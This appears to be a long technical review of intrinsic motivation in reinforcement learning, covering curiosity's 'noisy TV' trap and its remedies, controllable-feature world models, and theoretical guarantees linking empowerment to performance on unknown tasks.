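Another approach is to keep the uncontrollable part separate instead of deleting it. *Iso-Dream* (2022) uses a world model with separate branches for controllable and uncontrollable changes, and an inverse loss helps to separate the two. When the agent evaluates a situation, it predicts the uncontrollable branch forwards and combines the result with its own current state, so a self-driving car can anticipate where other vehicles will be. Its successor, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (2023), also lets the agent's state occasionally influence the uncontrollable branch, as when another driver brakes because the car has pulled out. This is more realistic, but it drops the independence assumption that the guarantees depend on.

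CF-JEPA, Byrd and colleagues' 2026 model with split features, uses 128 numbers for the controllable part and 64 for the rest. In one test, a simulated robot had to move a cube to a goal while 16 coloured rectangles slid along the edges of the image. The table shows how often three models came within a given distance of the goal.

| Distance allowed | No inverse loss | Inverse loss, one set of features | Inverse loss, split features |
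|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 55% | 79% | 83% |
| 4 cm | 44% | 58% | 64% |
| 3 cm | 36% | 38% | 53% |
| 2 cm | 21% | 22% | 35% |

The split features did best throughout, and their advantage was largest when the task required precision. However, these results are averages over only three training runs, and at 2 and 3 centimetres the advantage was about as large as the variation between runs.

In an earlier cube task, both models with an inverse loss performed about equally well, even with 128 rectangles, because the robot's controller could work out the arm movements without the camera. Success rates stayed the same when the researchers moved the camera to leave the robot out of view, so the task had not tested perception of the robot.

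Splitting the features lowers performance when the scene contains no distractions. Without rectangles, CF-JEPA succeeded in 61 per cent of trials with a thin two-jointed arm and 78 per cent with a T-shaped block, compared with 86 and 96 per cent for the model without an inverse loss. With two rectangles in view, CF-JEPA's success rate on the block task rose to 87 per cent. Byrd and colleagues suggest that training forces the model to put something in the uncontrollable part, so useful information ends up there if there are no distractions. In support, they found that the controllable part described the block's position and angle more accurately after training with rectangles.

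CF-JEPA does not yet solve the traffic-light problem, because it plans with only the controllable part of the state. The other part might encode the light's colour, but the planner would never use it. *Iso-Dream*'s agent uses both parts, though without a proof that the division is correct.

*Dueling World Models* (2026) builds the division into the model's structure instead of relying on an inverse loss to produce it. The model predicts the outcome of an action relative to the average over possible actions. A passing cloud contributes equally to the prediction for every action, so it cancels when the model subtracts the average. Bellemare and colleagues' "contingent region" in Atari games is based on a similar comparison of the results of different actions.

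### Dice and dials

The guarantees concern what the agent can affect, whether or not the effect is useful. They ensure that the encoder drops rain on a window, but also that it keeps every position of a detached combination lock. If the agent by the pond carried a four-dial lock, its 20 controllable states would become 200,000, and the factor S² in PPE's bound would grow a hundred million times.

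The theorems don't cover a die that the agent can roll. Its face depends on whether the agent rolled it, so it belongs to the controllable state rather than the exogenous state. The controllable state then responds randomly to actions, which violates the conditions for PPE, AC-State, ACDF and STEEL. Of the four earlier methods that Levine and colleagues compared with STEEL, only one allowed such randomness, and it required observations already divided into separate variables. They also describe a 2024 algorithm by Zakaria Mhammedi and others that works without this division but needs a simulator that can return to any earlier observation. Even a method that could handle the die would have to keep its face in the features, because the agent controls when the face changes.

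STEEL does cover one kind of noise that the agent can switch on. It doesn't require every observation to reveal the exogenous state, so the agent may turn a television on or off as long as its actions don't affect what is being broadcast. The controllable state then includes whether the television is on, but not what it shows. If pressing a button on a second television picks a random picture that stays until the next press, the picture is part of the controllable state, like the face of the die. An agent with a perfect filter and a reward for surprise would soon stop earning reward from the first television, but could earn it from the second indefinitely.

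## The television with a remote control

A single television can produce ambient noise, action-triggered noise and useless controllable variation. Suppose it can show 256 different pictures, and the agent senses only which one is on. The agent's reward from curiosity or empowerment depends on how the picture changes.

### Three televisions

A self-changing television switches at each step to one of its 256 pictures, chosen at random. Even a perfect model gives each picture a probability of 1/256, so an agent rewarded for surprisal on the raw image receives log₂ 256 = 8 bits per step for as long as it watches. The agent's empowerment is zero because its actions do not affect the picture.

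A button television keeps its picture until the agent presses a button, then switches to a different picture at random. Each press gives log₂ 255 ≈ 7.99 bits of surprisal. Empowerment is exactly 1 bit, because the agent controls whether the picture changes but not which of the other 255 pictures appears. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because the agent can still influence only whether the last picture differs from the first.

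A keypad television shows whichever picture the agent selects by number. Once the agent has learned the numbers, surprisal is zero, but its one-step empowerment is 8 bits. An agent on an open grid needs eleven steps to match that, which let it reach any of 265 cells.

| Television | Surprisal with a perfect model | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Self-changing | 8 bits per step | 0 bits |
| Button | 7.99 bits per press | 1 bit |
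| Keypad | 0 bits | 8 bits |

Curiosity about raw images therefore traps an agent at the self-changing television or the button television. A filter that keeps only what the agent affects prevents the self-changing television from trapping it, but not the button television. An agent that maximizes empowerment avoids the self-changing television and places little value on the button, but it gets trapped at the keypad.

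The keypad still attracts the agent when it looks further ahead. Suppose the keypad television is on the open grid and the agent senses both its position and the picture. If it starts at the keypad with eleven steps, it can select a picture and then walk to any of the 221 cells within ten steps, or leave the picture unchanged and walk for all eleven. That makes 56,620 outcomes, or 15.8 bits, compared with 8.05 bits for an agent too far away to use the keypad. The button is a much weaker attraction. Over one step, it gives an agent that can already stay put or move in four directions a sixth distinguishable outcome, which raises empowerment from 2.32 bits to 2.58.

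*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this pattern. Under certain conditions, features learned by maximising empowerment capture everything relevant to control and nothing else. They would leave out the pictures on the self-changing television and keep those the keypad controls, without a training task to show that the self-changing pictures are useless.

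Rewarding information gain produces a different result again. If the agent knows the 256 pictures but not their numbers, learning the whole keypad provides log₂(256!) ≈ 1,684 bits of information, which an ideal learner receives only once. An agent rewarded for surprisal passes that total after 211 presses of the button and can keep collecting reward forever.

### How the pictures get into the features

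The Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which handled a block of white noise in *Doom*, learns its features by inferring the agent's actions. As with the die, its inverse model has to detect that the picture has changed. But the encoder processes one image at a time, so it can't output "changed" as a feature. Instead, it has to encode each picture in enough detail for the inverse model to compare the two. If two pictures had the same features, the inverse model couldn't distinguish a jump between them from waiting. An encoder that makes every press detectable must therefore give all 256 pictures different features, so the features contain the full 8 bits of information about which picture is showing.

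A coarser description would work almost as well. If the encoder sorted the pictures into 16 groups of 16, the inverse model would miss only 15 presses in 255 (about 6 per cent). But the group would still be unpredictable, so each press would give about 4 bits of surprisal.

The inverse loss doesn't penalise surplus detail, so it doesn't push the encoder towards the coarser description. If the forward loss also trained the encoder, it couldn't remove the pictures completely without hiding the press of the remote, but it could shrink the numerical differences between pictures until they produced little reward. In Burda and colleagues' version of the module, the forward loss doesn't train the encoder, so this can't happen. They also normalised the features to keep the size of the reward consistent.

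### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues tested the problem by adding a television to their maze of nine rooms, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. The agent again had to reach the farthest room. The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse-dynamics features and random features. Given enough time, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The goal probably helped by giving them a reason to leave the television. An agent with only intrinsic reward would not have had that reason.

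In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues repeated the idea in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, with no task reward. They added an action that replaced the next game image with random photographs. Agents with inverse-dynamics features did badly, as did agents with RND, the novelty bonus that Never Give Up also uses. The RND reward from a television with 256 pictures should fade as the pictures become familiar, but a large enough supply of photographs stays unfamiliar.

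An RND agent can also linger near noise that it doesn't control. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) put a television that changed by itself in one room of a grid world. An agent with RND spent two to four times as long in that room as SGCRL, an agent that learns by trying to reach a given goal. The RND agent visited 91 per cent of 371 states and SGCRL visited 36 per cent, but the states included the television's readings, so much of the RND agent's coverage could come from watching television rather than from good exploration. Success rates fell only modestly, by about 11 per cent for RND and 8 per cent for SGCRL.

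The Atari game *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, has a built-in equivalent of the television. Leaving a maze and returning moves the banks to random places, and dynamite explodes at unpredictable times. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed from gameplay videos that a curious agent with inverse-dynamics features kept entering and leaving the maze while dropping dynamite. Burda and colleagues had reported no such attraction to randomness in their games. The behavior is easy to miss because the trapped agent scores well, as banks sometimes reappear right under the car. Mavor-Parker and colleagues measured how much of the maze the car covered and found that coverage fell sharply as the score rose.

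### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' remedy is to estimate how much of the prediction error is noise and subtract it. Their forward model has two outputs for each pixel: a forecast of its value and a variance σ̂², which estimates how far the true value will typically be from the forecast. It trains on the loss

L = ½·(error)²/σ̂² + (λ/2)·ln σ̂²

A large variance reduces the first term but increases the second. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest when σ̂² equals the average squared error. The reward is the average over all pixels of

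(error)² − η·σ̂²

Suppose a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best forecast is 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. The variance output learns to predict 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward falls to zero. It doesn't matter whether the agent triggered the noise, so the method should work whether the television changes on its own or when the agent presses a button.

In *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, the noise-subtracting agent did much better than all its rivals when the television was present. Without the television, inverse-dynamics features and RND did better, probably because the noise-subtracting agent predicted raw pixels, which are generally a poor basis for curiosity. In a grid world with four or six rooms, an extra action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. This greatly reduced the number of states that an ordinary curious agent visited but had almost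 no effect on the noise-subtracting one.

These settings subtracted more than the actual noise from the agents' rewards. In *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, η was 2, so an accurate noise estimate would give the random pixel a reward of −0.25. In the grid world, λ was 0.1, for which the loss is lowest when the estimated variance is ten times the average squared error. The researchers set negative rewards to zero in the grid world. Subtracting too much makes it easier for an agent to escape a television, but it could also keep the agent away from partly random places it could still learn about, such as a patch of ice.

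The variance estimate also has to separate noise from what the model hasn't learned yet, and Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees this. A model that can't yet predict something can reduce its loss by treating it as noise, which removes the reward for learning it. The estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar states, where an exploring agent needs them most.

### Explaining the outcome afterwards

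Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, avoid estimating the noise. Their example is a player who bets that a hidden die will show six, and loses. The player couldn't have predicted the loss but can infer afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. Given that fact, anyone who knows the rules can work out that the bet lost. So the loss, though unpredictable, doesn't show that the player has anything left to learn about the game.

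In their method, a network called the generator sees the current state x, the action a and the next state x′, and produces a summary z of whatever was unpredictable. A second network, f, then tries to reconstruct x′ from x, a and z. The reward is the average of

(1/λ)·‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖² + log[p(z|x, a)/p(z)]

The first term is the reconstruction error. With this term alone, the generator could copy x′ into z, and the agent would never earn a reward. The second term prevents this by penalising a z that depends on the state and action. The networks train to reduce the sum of the two terms, while the agent seeks out situations where the sum is high.

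On the button television, z can be the number of places, from 1 to 255, that a press moves through the list of pictures. The reconstruction then adds z to the current picture's number if the agent pressed, and ignores z if it waited. If the generator also produces a random z when the agent waits, z carries no information about the state or action. Both terms are then zero, and the agent no longer gets a reward for pressing the button. A copy of the new picture would not work as z, because it would always match the current picture after the agent waited.

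Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for a small enough λ, the reward is at least as large as the KL divergence between the world's true behaviour and the agent's model. They also prove that the reward falls to zero once training reaches the best possible networks, if the networks can represent the world exactly. Ordinary surprisal is also at least as large as that KL divergence, but it falls only to the entropy of the outcomes.

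They added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method that predicts features learned by a slowly changing copy of its own encoder. The test was a small maze with four moving blocks, each with a marker behind it, and the agents had no task reward:

- With no added noise, BYOL-Explore, RND and the hindsight agent all reached the four markers.
- When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore rarely got beyond the first two markers, while the others explored the whole maze.
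- When random pixels covered the view on a quarter of the steps, whatever the agent did, BYOL-Explore and RND both did worse. The hindsight agent took slightly longer to adapt but then did as well as before.
- When the pixels appeared only if the agent chose to do nothing, BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly. RND also suffered badly, while the hindsight agent did as well as without noise.

The last two tests used the same kind of pixel noise, so they show how much worse noise can be when the agent controls it. In the third test, three quarters of the views were clean, but in the fourth the agent could make every view noisy.

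The benefit also appeared in harder games. One test used "sticky actions", a standard way of adding randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action. Under this setting, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* on curiosity alone, while the hindsight agent found most of the rooms. The main comparisons used only three runs per method, and a broader test on ten hard games used one.

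Jarrett and colleagues also tested *Bank Heist*, and their results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones from Mavor-Parker and colleagues. Jarrett and colleagues used the game's score to measure exploration, and their trapped agent scored badly while their hindsight agent scored far better. In the earlier experiment, the trapped agent scored well, and subtracting noise increased its coverage of the maze but lowered its score. The algorithms differ, but the score in this game isn't a reliable guide to whether an agent has escaped the trap.

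### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues base their reward on learning progress. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how wrong the previous version of the dynamics model would typically have been in the same situation. If ε is the logarithm of the dynamics model's current mean squared error, and g is the error model's prediction of that logarithm for the previous version, the reward is

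r_int = g(o, a) − ε(o′)

where o and o′ are the observations before and after action a. If the typical squared error has fallen from 0.2 to 0.1 since the last update, the reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For the random black-and-white pixel, the error stays at 0.25 from one version to the next, so the reward is zero.

The agent could instead keep a copy of the old dynamics model and compare it with the new one on each observation. Hou and colleagues show that the result of this comparison can be negative even when the model has gained information, so they use an expected error. They prove that, if the noise is Gaussian and independent from step to step, an idealised version of their reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the proof doesn't rule out a larger reward for a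 smaller gain.

The main practical advantage of Learning Progress Monitoring is speed. In one test, an image of a 0 always led to the same image, while an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Learning Progress Monitoring gave similar rewards for both transitions from the start, and both rewards fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Noise subtraction took about 400 steps and rewarded the two transitions differently along the way, so an agent using it would have favoured the random digits until then.

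### Seven methods on a mountain

Hou and colleagues then compared seven methods in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent observes only the car's position and velocity. In the noisy version, it also sets a second control at each step. If it sets this control above zero, the car freezes and the agent sees random numbers instead of the true position and velocity. The researchers divided the possible states into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited, averaged over five runs:

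| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Noise subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME, a bonus based on distances between states | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
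| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Inverse-dynamics features went from almost the best coverage to the worst. The test was probably especially hard for them because the noise appears in the same two numbers as the car's position and velocity. A filter can ignore a television in the corner of an image, but an encoder that dropped these two numbers could not infer how the agent was driving. Some loss of coverage is also unavoidable, because the car doesn't move while the agent triggers noise.

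Noise subtraction lost 60 per cent of its coverage when noise was added, although it was designed to handle noise. Its slow start may be part of the reason, though its coverage was already poor without noise. Learning Progress Monitoring had the smallest drop, but four methods beat it without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its coverage had a spread of 14.6 percentage points.

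### A noisy wall and random photographs

For a more realistic test, Hou and colleagues used MiniWorld, a three-dimensional simulator. Their maze had three rooms in the shape of an N, each with its own wall textures, and 2,176 places an agent could visit. The agents had no task reward. One version of the maze had no noise, one had a wall in the middle room that showed random pixels, and one replaced the agent's view with a random photograph whenever the agent chose to do nothing.

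According to the paper's text, Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest coverage in all three versions, averaging 1,347.6 places. In the paper's figure, however, Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance has the best result in the maze without noise, at 1,276.1 places. Learning Progress Monitoring has the best results in the other two versions, with 1,434.0 places for the noisy wall and 1,340.0 for the photographs. Those numbers and the stated average imply that Learning Progress Monitoring came a close second without noise, at about 1,269 places.

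The method also appears to have explored more with noise than without. Noise is unlikely to help a method designed to ignore it, so differences of about 100 places may be due to chance, even though each result is an average of ten runs. The method's average lead over the next-best one was about that size, at 95 places. The decline of the other methods, which was worst with the photographs, stands out more.

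With the photographs, unlike the button television, the inverse model can detect the idle action without comparing two pictures, because a photograph looks nothing like a maze. One feature for "photograph" would be enough. The photograph's content can still get into the features, because the inverse loss doesn't penalise it.

The Atari tests used the same trick and added a reward for playing well. Each game had two extra idle actions, and in the noisy version an idle action showed a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring had the best score in four of six comparisons. Noise reduced its score by 3.9 per cent in *Space Invaders* and 4.7 per cent in *Up'n Down*, and made almost no difference in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME had the best score in *Space Invaders* without noise but lost its entire score with noise. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module did about as well as Learning Progress Monitoring in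 a grid maze with deadly lava, and both clearly beat the other methods there.

### A learned noise floor

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, start from a different objective, the total improvement in the model's predictions of everything the agent has experienced so far. Computing this at every step would mean running the model on the agent's whole history. But when they add up the improvements over all of training without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel, leaving for each experience the error at the time minus the error at the end of training. They approximate the final error by the lowest average error the model will ever reach, which is the noise floor if the model is good enough.

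A second network, the critic, estimates this floor. After each step, the world model trains on the new observation, and the critic learns to predict the error that remains. The reward is

r_int = error before the update − critic's estimate

Older rewards correspond to cruder estimates of the error floor. Setting the floor to zero gives ordinary prediction error, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. Setting it to the remaining error on the same observation gives a simple form of learning progress, which is noisy because it relies on a single sample. The critic averages over many samples and can generalise between similar situations.

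Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a 30-by-30 grid where every cell showed a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half, each cell's pattern was fixed. In the other, it changed at random on every visit. The agent started on the random side, at the boundary. After 35,000 steps, they measured the model's error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs:

| Reward | Final error |
|---|---|
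| Critic with the true noise floor | 1.74 |
| Critic with a learned noise floor | 1.86 |
| RND on the agent's position | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| RND on the pixels | 6.84 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |

Predicting 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of 7.07, so the agent rewarded for prediction error learned almost nothing about the learnable half. The agent with the learned critic spent 71 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in that half, compared with 43 per cent for random movement and 95 per cent for the agent that knew the true noise floor. Surprisingly, random movement beat the simple form of learning progress, though it did well partly because the grid had no walls.

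The critic came within 5 per cent of the true noise floor for the random cells after 400 steps. It can be quick because it has to learn only the size of the errors, not the patterns themselves. Early in training, though, errors are also large in the learnable cells, so the critic overestimates the floor there until the model improves. This could be a more serious problem for things that take a long time to learn, because they would look like noise at first. The critic has so far been tested only on this grid, where the noise depended on location and there was no button.

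### Robots that make their own noise

An agent can produce unpredictability even without a television or random physics. In Zarifis and colleagues' simulated robot arms, large actions caused large changes in the features the model had to predict, so they tended to cause large errors. When the agent's reward included the raw prediction error, it learned to make stronger and less smooth movements. Many of the errors, though real, came from the force of the movement rather than from anything especially informative.

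The researchers replaced the raw error e with

max(0, log e − log b)

where b is a second network's prediction of the usual error for that state and action. A violent movement with an error of 0.4 earns nothing if errors of 0.4 are usual for such movements. A gentle one with an error of 0.2 earns ln 2 if the usual error is 0.1.

With this change, the arms gathered better training images. Adding the raw error reduced the autoencoder's error by 6.8 per cent compared with curiosity about images alone, less than half the reduction from the adjusted error. The change didn't discourage the robots from moving objects. When Zarifis and colleagues put objects in the scene, the farthest the agent moved an object averaged 17.9 centimetres with the adjusted reward and 12.2 with only visual curiosity. The arms also moved more smoothly, though the evidence for this is weaker, as it comes from looking at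 example movements.

### The keypad is still there

All these methods reward what the agent can learn rather than what it can control. In one sense this protects them from the keypad television, because the reward stops once the agent knows the numbers. But the reward for using a crane's control panel would also stop once the agent had learned how it works, because these methods don't measure whether control is useful. A larger keypad could also occupy the agent for a very long time. If each ten-digit number produced its own arbitrary picture, the agent would learn something from every new number, and after trying a million it would still have 99.99 per cent left.

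Methods that subtract noise can't fix empowerment either. Empowerment already subtracts the entropy that remains once the action is known, and the keypad has no noise to subtract.

Potential-based shaping comes closer to solving the problem because it limits how much an agent can gain from any intrinsic reward. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, use rewards of the form

F = γ·φ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

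where h_t is everything the agent has experienced up to step t, γ is the discount factor, and φ, the potential, measures how desirable the agent's situation and knowledge are. The agent earns a reward when φ rises and loses it when φ falls. Over time, the intermediate terms cancel.

Empowerment could serve as the potential. Suppose γ is 0.99, and the agent walks from a place where it has 2 bits of empowerment to the keypad, where it has 8. It earns 0.99 × 8 − 2 = 5.92 on arrival, loses 0.08 for each further step it stays, and loses 6.02 if it walks back. An agent rewarded directly with empowerment would earn 8 for every step at the keypad. Lidayan and colleagues include empowerment in their classification of intrinsic rewards and argue that almost any such reward can take this form, but their experiments use other intrinsic rewards.

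For curiosity, they propose splitting the reward into two parts, each based on a potential. The first potential is a fixed model's error in the current state, which encourages the agent to visit novel places. The second is the highest accuracy the learning model has so far reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching television can't raise that accuracy indefinitely, and the agent can't accumulate reward by staying where the fixed model's error is high. The fixed model and the examples can change only between episodes.

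In one of their demonstrations, which resembles a keypad, an agent had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. A bonus for varied actions made it keep pulling useless levers even after it had found the right one. When the potential was the number of different levers tried, the agent explored more than without a bonus, but still settled on the right lever. They found a similar contrast in MountainCar. An agent rewarded for its distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the episode and the rewards. A potential based on the greatest distance so far helped the agent reach the goal sooner.

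Lidayan and colleagues prove that potentials of this second kind, which never fall and have an upper limit, eventually leave the best policy for the task almost unchanged. The guarantee doesn't limit how long the agent plays with the keypad before it learns better. The guarantee also requires a task. Whatever the agent does, the shaping rewards add up to −φ(h₀) over an unlimited horizon, where h₀ is the agent's starting point. If there is no other reward, every policy has the same total, and the agent has no reason to prefer the keypad or anything else.

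## Empowerment as preparation for unknown tasks

The main argument for empowerment as an objective is that it prepares an agent for tasks it hasn't been given yet, since an agent with many reliable options can probably do whatever someone later asks of it. Salge and colleagues included a version of this claim among the three main hypotheses behind empowerment research. In their version, a motivation that doesn't depend on any task can still produce behaviour that helps with a range of goals. They didn't consider the evidence conclusive, and they warned that such general hypotheses may be unsuitable for experiments until someone applies them to a specific scenario.

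Empowerment may prepare an agent for a range of goals, but not for every goal. An agent that stays at the television's keypad has 8 bits of control over the picture but is no better prepared for a task in another room. The pendulum is only weak evidence that empowerment helps with a range of goals, because the upright position that people wanted happened to be the one with the most control. A fairer test would use tasks that nobody picked with empowerment in mind. Ji and colleagues did this mathematically, by drawing the rewards at random.

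### The radius of the reachable future

Their first theorem, which explained why empowered states are central, has a short formula. If P(s₀) is the set of probability distributions over future states that the agent could produce from a state s₀, the potential empowerment of s₀ is

E_pot(s₀) = min over q of [max over p in P(s₀) of KL(p‖q)]

The formula describes a guessing game. An observer must choose one forecast q without knowing which policy the agent will follow. KL(p‖q) is the observer's average extra surprisal from using q when the true distribution is p. The observer chooses the q that makes the largest possible extra surprisal as small as it can be, and that minimized value is the agent's empowerment. Geometrically, q is the centre of the smallest ball that contains every reachable future, and empowerment is the ball's radius.

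On the bumped table, placing the coin heads up gives heads with probability 0.9, and placing it tails up gives heads with probability 0.1. The observer's best forecast for heads is 0.5, so the extra surprisal is 0.9·log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits for either placement. This equals the channel capacity.

Ji and colleagues also express empowerment as time saved. Suppose an agent always starts from the same place and has four skills, each leading to a different room. If it picks a skill at random each time, it needs four trips on average to reach a particular room, compared with one if it knows which skill leads there. On a logarithmic scale, the saving is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits, which is the agent's empowerment. This is the most direct link between empowerment and tasks, at least for tasks that consist of reaching a place.

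The central state need not be in the middle of the map. In the experiment with the key, the agent started at the bottom of a corridor in a 5-by-5 grid, and the key lay at the top. The agent could move in four directions, stay put, and pick up or drop the key. When Ji and colleagues rewarded it for potential empowerment, it walked up the corridor, took the key and came back to the central cell. It had passed through that cell on the way up, but without the key it could reach much less from there.

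The researchers calculated the empowerment of each state from the grid's true rules, so the experiment shows that empowerment can make a tool worth fetching, but not that an agent would find out what the tool does. Mantiuk and colleagues' empowerment agent had to learn the rules for itself and never left its first room, though it looked only one step ahead.

### A guarantee for rewards drawn at random

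A central state is valuable only if it helps with tasks. In the second theorem, the agent waits at s₀ with a ready-made set of skills. Someone then draws a reward for each state from a bell curve with mean zero, independently of the rewards for other states. The agent learns the rewards and follows the skill with the highest expected reward. J is that expected reward, averaged over many draws. An agent with only one skill has a J of zero, because good and bad draws cancel out. For any set of skills in a world with separate, countable states,

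J ≥ I / (c·√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

Here I is the mutual information between the skill and the future state, measured in nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). If four skills each lead with certainty to a different room, I = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so J is at least about 0.69.

The proof has two steps. First, whatever the rewards turn out to be, the agent's best skill does at least as well as the better of one particular skill and a skill picked at random. On average, being able to choose between those two increases the reward in proportion to the difference between the particular skill's future and the average future. The second step shows that mutual information can't be large unless these differences are large too.

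If each skill leads with certainty to a different room and there are no other places to go, we can easily calculate J exactly and compare it with the guarantee. By the theorem's convention, the variance of each room's reward equals the number of rooms, so that dividing a room in two doesn't change how much the agent's returns vary.

| Rooms | Empowerment (bits) | Guaranteed J | Exact J |
|---|---|---|---|
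| 2 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.03 | 4.03 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.37 | 7.06 |

The guarantee is a loose bound, and it gets looser as the number of rooms grows. Ji and colleagues found the same pattern, and also that the bound tightens as the agent's actions become more reliable. The bound is most informative for an agent with strong control over a few distinct outcomes.

The theorem supports Salge and colleagues' hypothesis for one kind of uncertainty about the future, in which rewards favour no state over any other. Every option is then equally likely to matter, and empowerment also gives every option equal weight.

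### Where the guarantee stops

Even under that assumption, more empowerment doesn't always mean a higher J. Ji and colleagues compare two starting points. From the first, the agent can reach either of two rooms with certainty, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From the second, it can aim for any of three rooms, but it reaches the one it aims for only 77 per cent of the time and each of the others 12 per cent of the time, so it has 0.57 bits. Empowerment is higher at the first starting point, but J is higher at the second (0.95, compared with 0.80 at the first).

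The order changes because mistakes reduce information faster than they reduce reward. Suppose the agent with three rooms used to never miss and now misses one time in five. Its empowerment falls by 58 per cent, from 1.58 bits to 0.66, because an observer who sees it in a room can no longer be sure it meant to go there. Its expected gain from being able to choose falls by only 30 per cent, because it still gets the reward it wants most of the time.

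The example depends partly on scaling, because the convention gives larger rewards to the starting point with more rooms. If the rewards were the same size, the first starting point would be very slightly ahead. But raising the second's success rate from 77 to 80 per cent would reverse the order again, so the failure doesn't depend on the convention.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* offers some evidence of how often the ranking fails in worlds that weren't designed to make it fail. It describes a simulation of 1,000 random worlds, each with 50 states. In every state, a person had eight actions that led with random probabilities to five outcomes, and any outcome could be the person's goal. The simulation ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises as the goals become more attainable. The average rank correlation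 (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, so the two rankings agreed on roughly four out of five pairs of states. Empowerment was a fair guide in these worlds, but they contained no outcomes that were irrelevant to every goal.

A more serious failure occurs in continuous spaces, where skills that end within a millimetre of each other can raise empowerment without limit but bring almost no benefit. A million distinguishable end points within a millimetre of the same spot give about 20 bits of empowerment. If the reward is smooth and changes by at most one unit per metre, the best and worst of these skills differ by at most 0.002 units. The formula for separate states would still give a J of at least 6.8. It fails here because it assumes that each point's reward is independent of its neighbours', whereas a smooth reward gives neighbouring points nearly the same value.

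The guarantee can also fail in an ordinary grid if some differences between states matter less than others. In the simplest case, every possible task gives the same reward in all four rooms. The agent still has 2 bits of empowerment, but its choice of room doesn't affect its reward. Ji and colleagues prove that a state can have arbitrarily high empowerment and still give no advantage, even if the total variance of the rewards stays fixed.

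The general formula multiplies the guarantee by the smallest standard deviation of the reward along any contrast between states. If no task distinguishes between two positions of a detached combination lock, that standard deviation is zero, and so is the guarantee for the whole world. An agent may still benefit from its skills in such a world, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. An agent that maximises empowerment may also go to the lock and ignore the places where rewards vary.

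### Practice before the goal is known

In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis with agents that learn. They first trained each agent to seek empowerment in a grid, where it could move in four directions or wait. They then measured how quickly it learned to reach a goal cell.

The length of the horizon caused the same difficulty as in the 10-by-10 maze. With a horizon of 32 steps, the agent could reach most cells from anywhere, so empowerment was nearly uniform. Schneider and colleagues avoided choosing one horizon by adding up many:

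E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λ·E₂(s) + λ²·E₃(s) + …

Here Eₙ is n-step empowerment, the sum runs up to the length of an episode, and λ was 0.95. The terms with long horizons add almost the same amount to every state, so the shorter horizons largely determine which states the agent prefers. Performance depended strongly on the horizon when the agent used only one, but it hardly depended on λ.

The benefit varied with the learning algorithm. It was clearest for REINFORCE, a simple method with a very noisy learning signal, and smaller for an actor-critic method, which steadies learning with a running estimate of future reward. Schneider and colleagues report faster learning and better final results for DQN, which learns the value of each action, though the difference was small. They found no clear improvement for PPO, a widely used and more stable algorithm. They suggest that empowerment steadies the early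 stages of learning, which matters less if the algorithm already does so.

They also compared two policies based on empowerment. One moved towards states with high empowerment. The other chose actions with the probabilities that achieve channel capacity in the current state, without trying to reach states with higher empowerment. Both helped REINFORCE, but the first helped more, so being in a highly empowered state seems to have been useful in itself.

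These tests closely match the theorem's favourable assumption. The REINFORCE and actor-critic agents trained separately on every possible goal cell, so no part of the grid mattered more than any other, and there was nothing useless to control. They were also compared with agents that had no earlier training, rather than with agents that had practised by seeking novelty. Mantiuk and colleagues compared empowerment with novelty-seeking and found that empowerment prepared agents better in randomly changing worlds but worse in predictable ones.

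### Measuring the control of language-model agents

Empowerment can also be used to measure how capable an agent already is. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) estimated it for language models that act through text, such as by browsing websites. They measured effective empowerment, the control an agent actually exerts.

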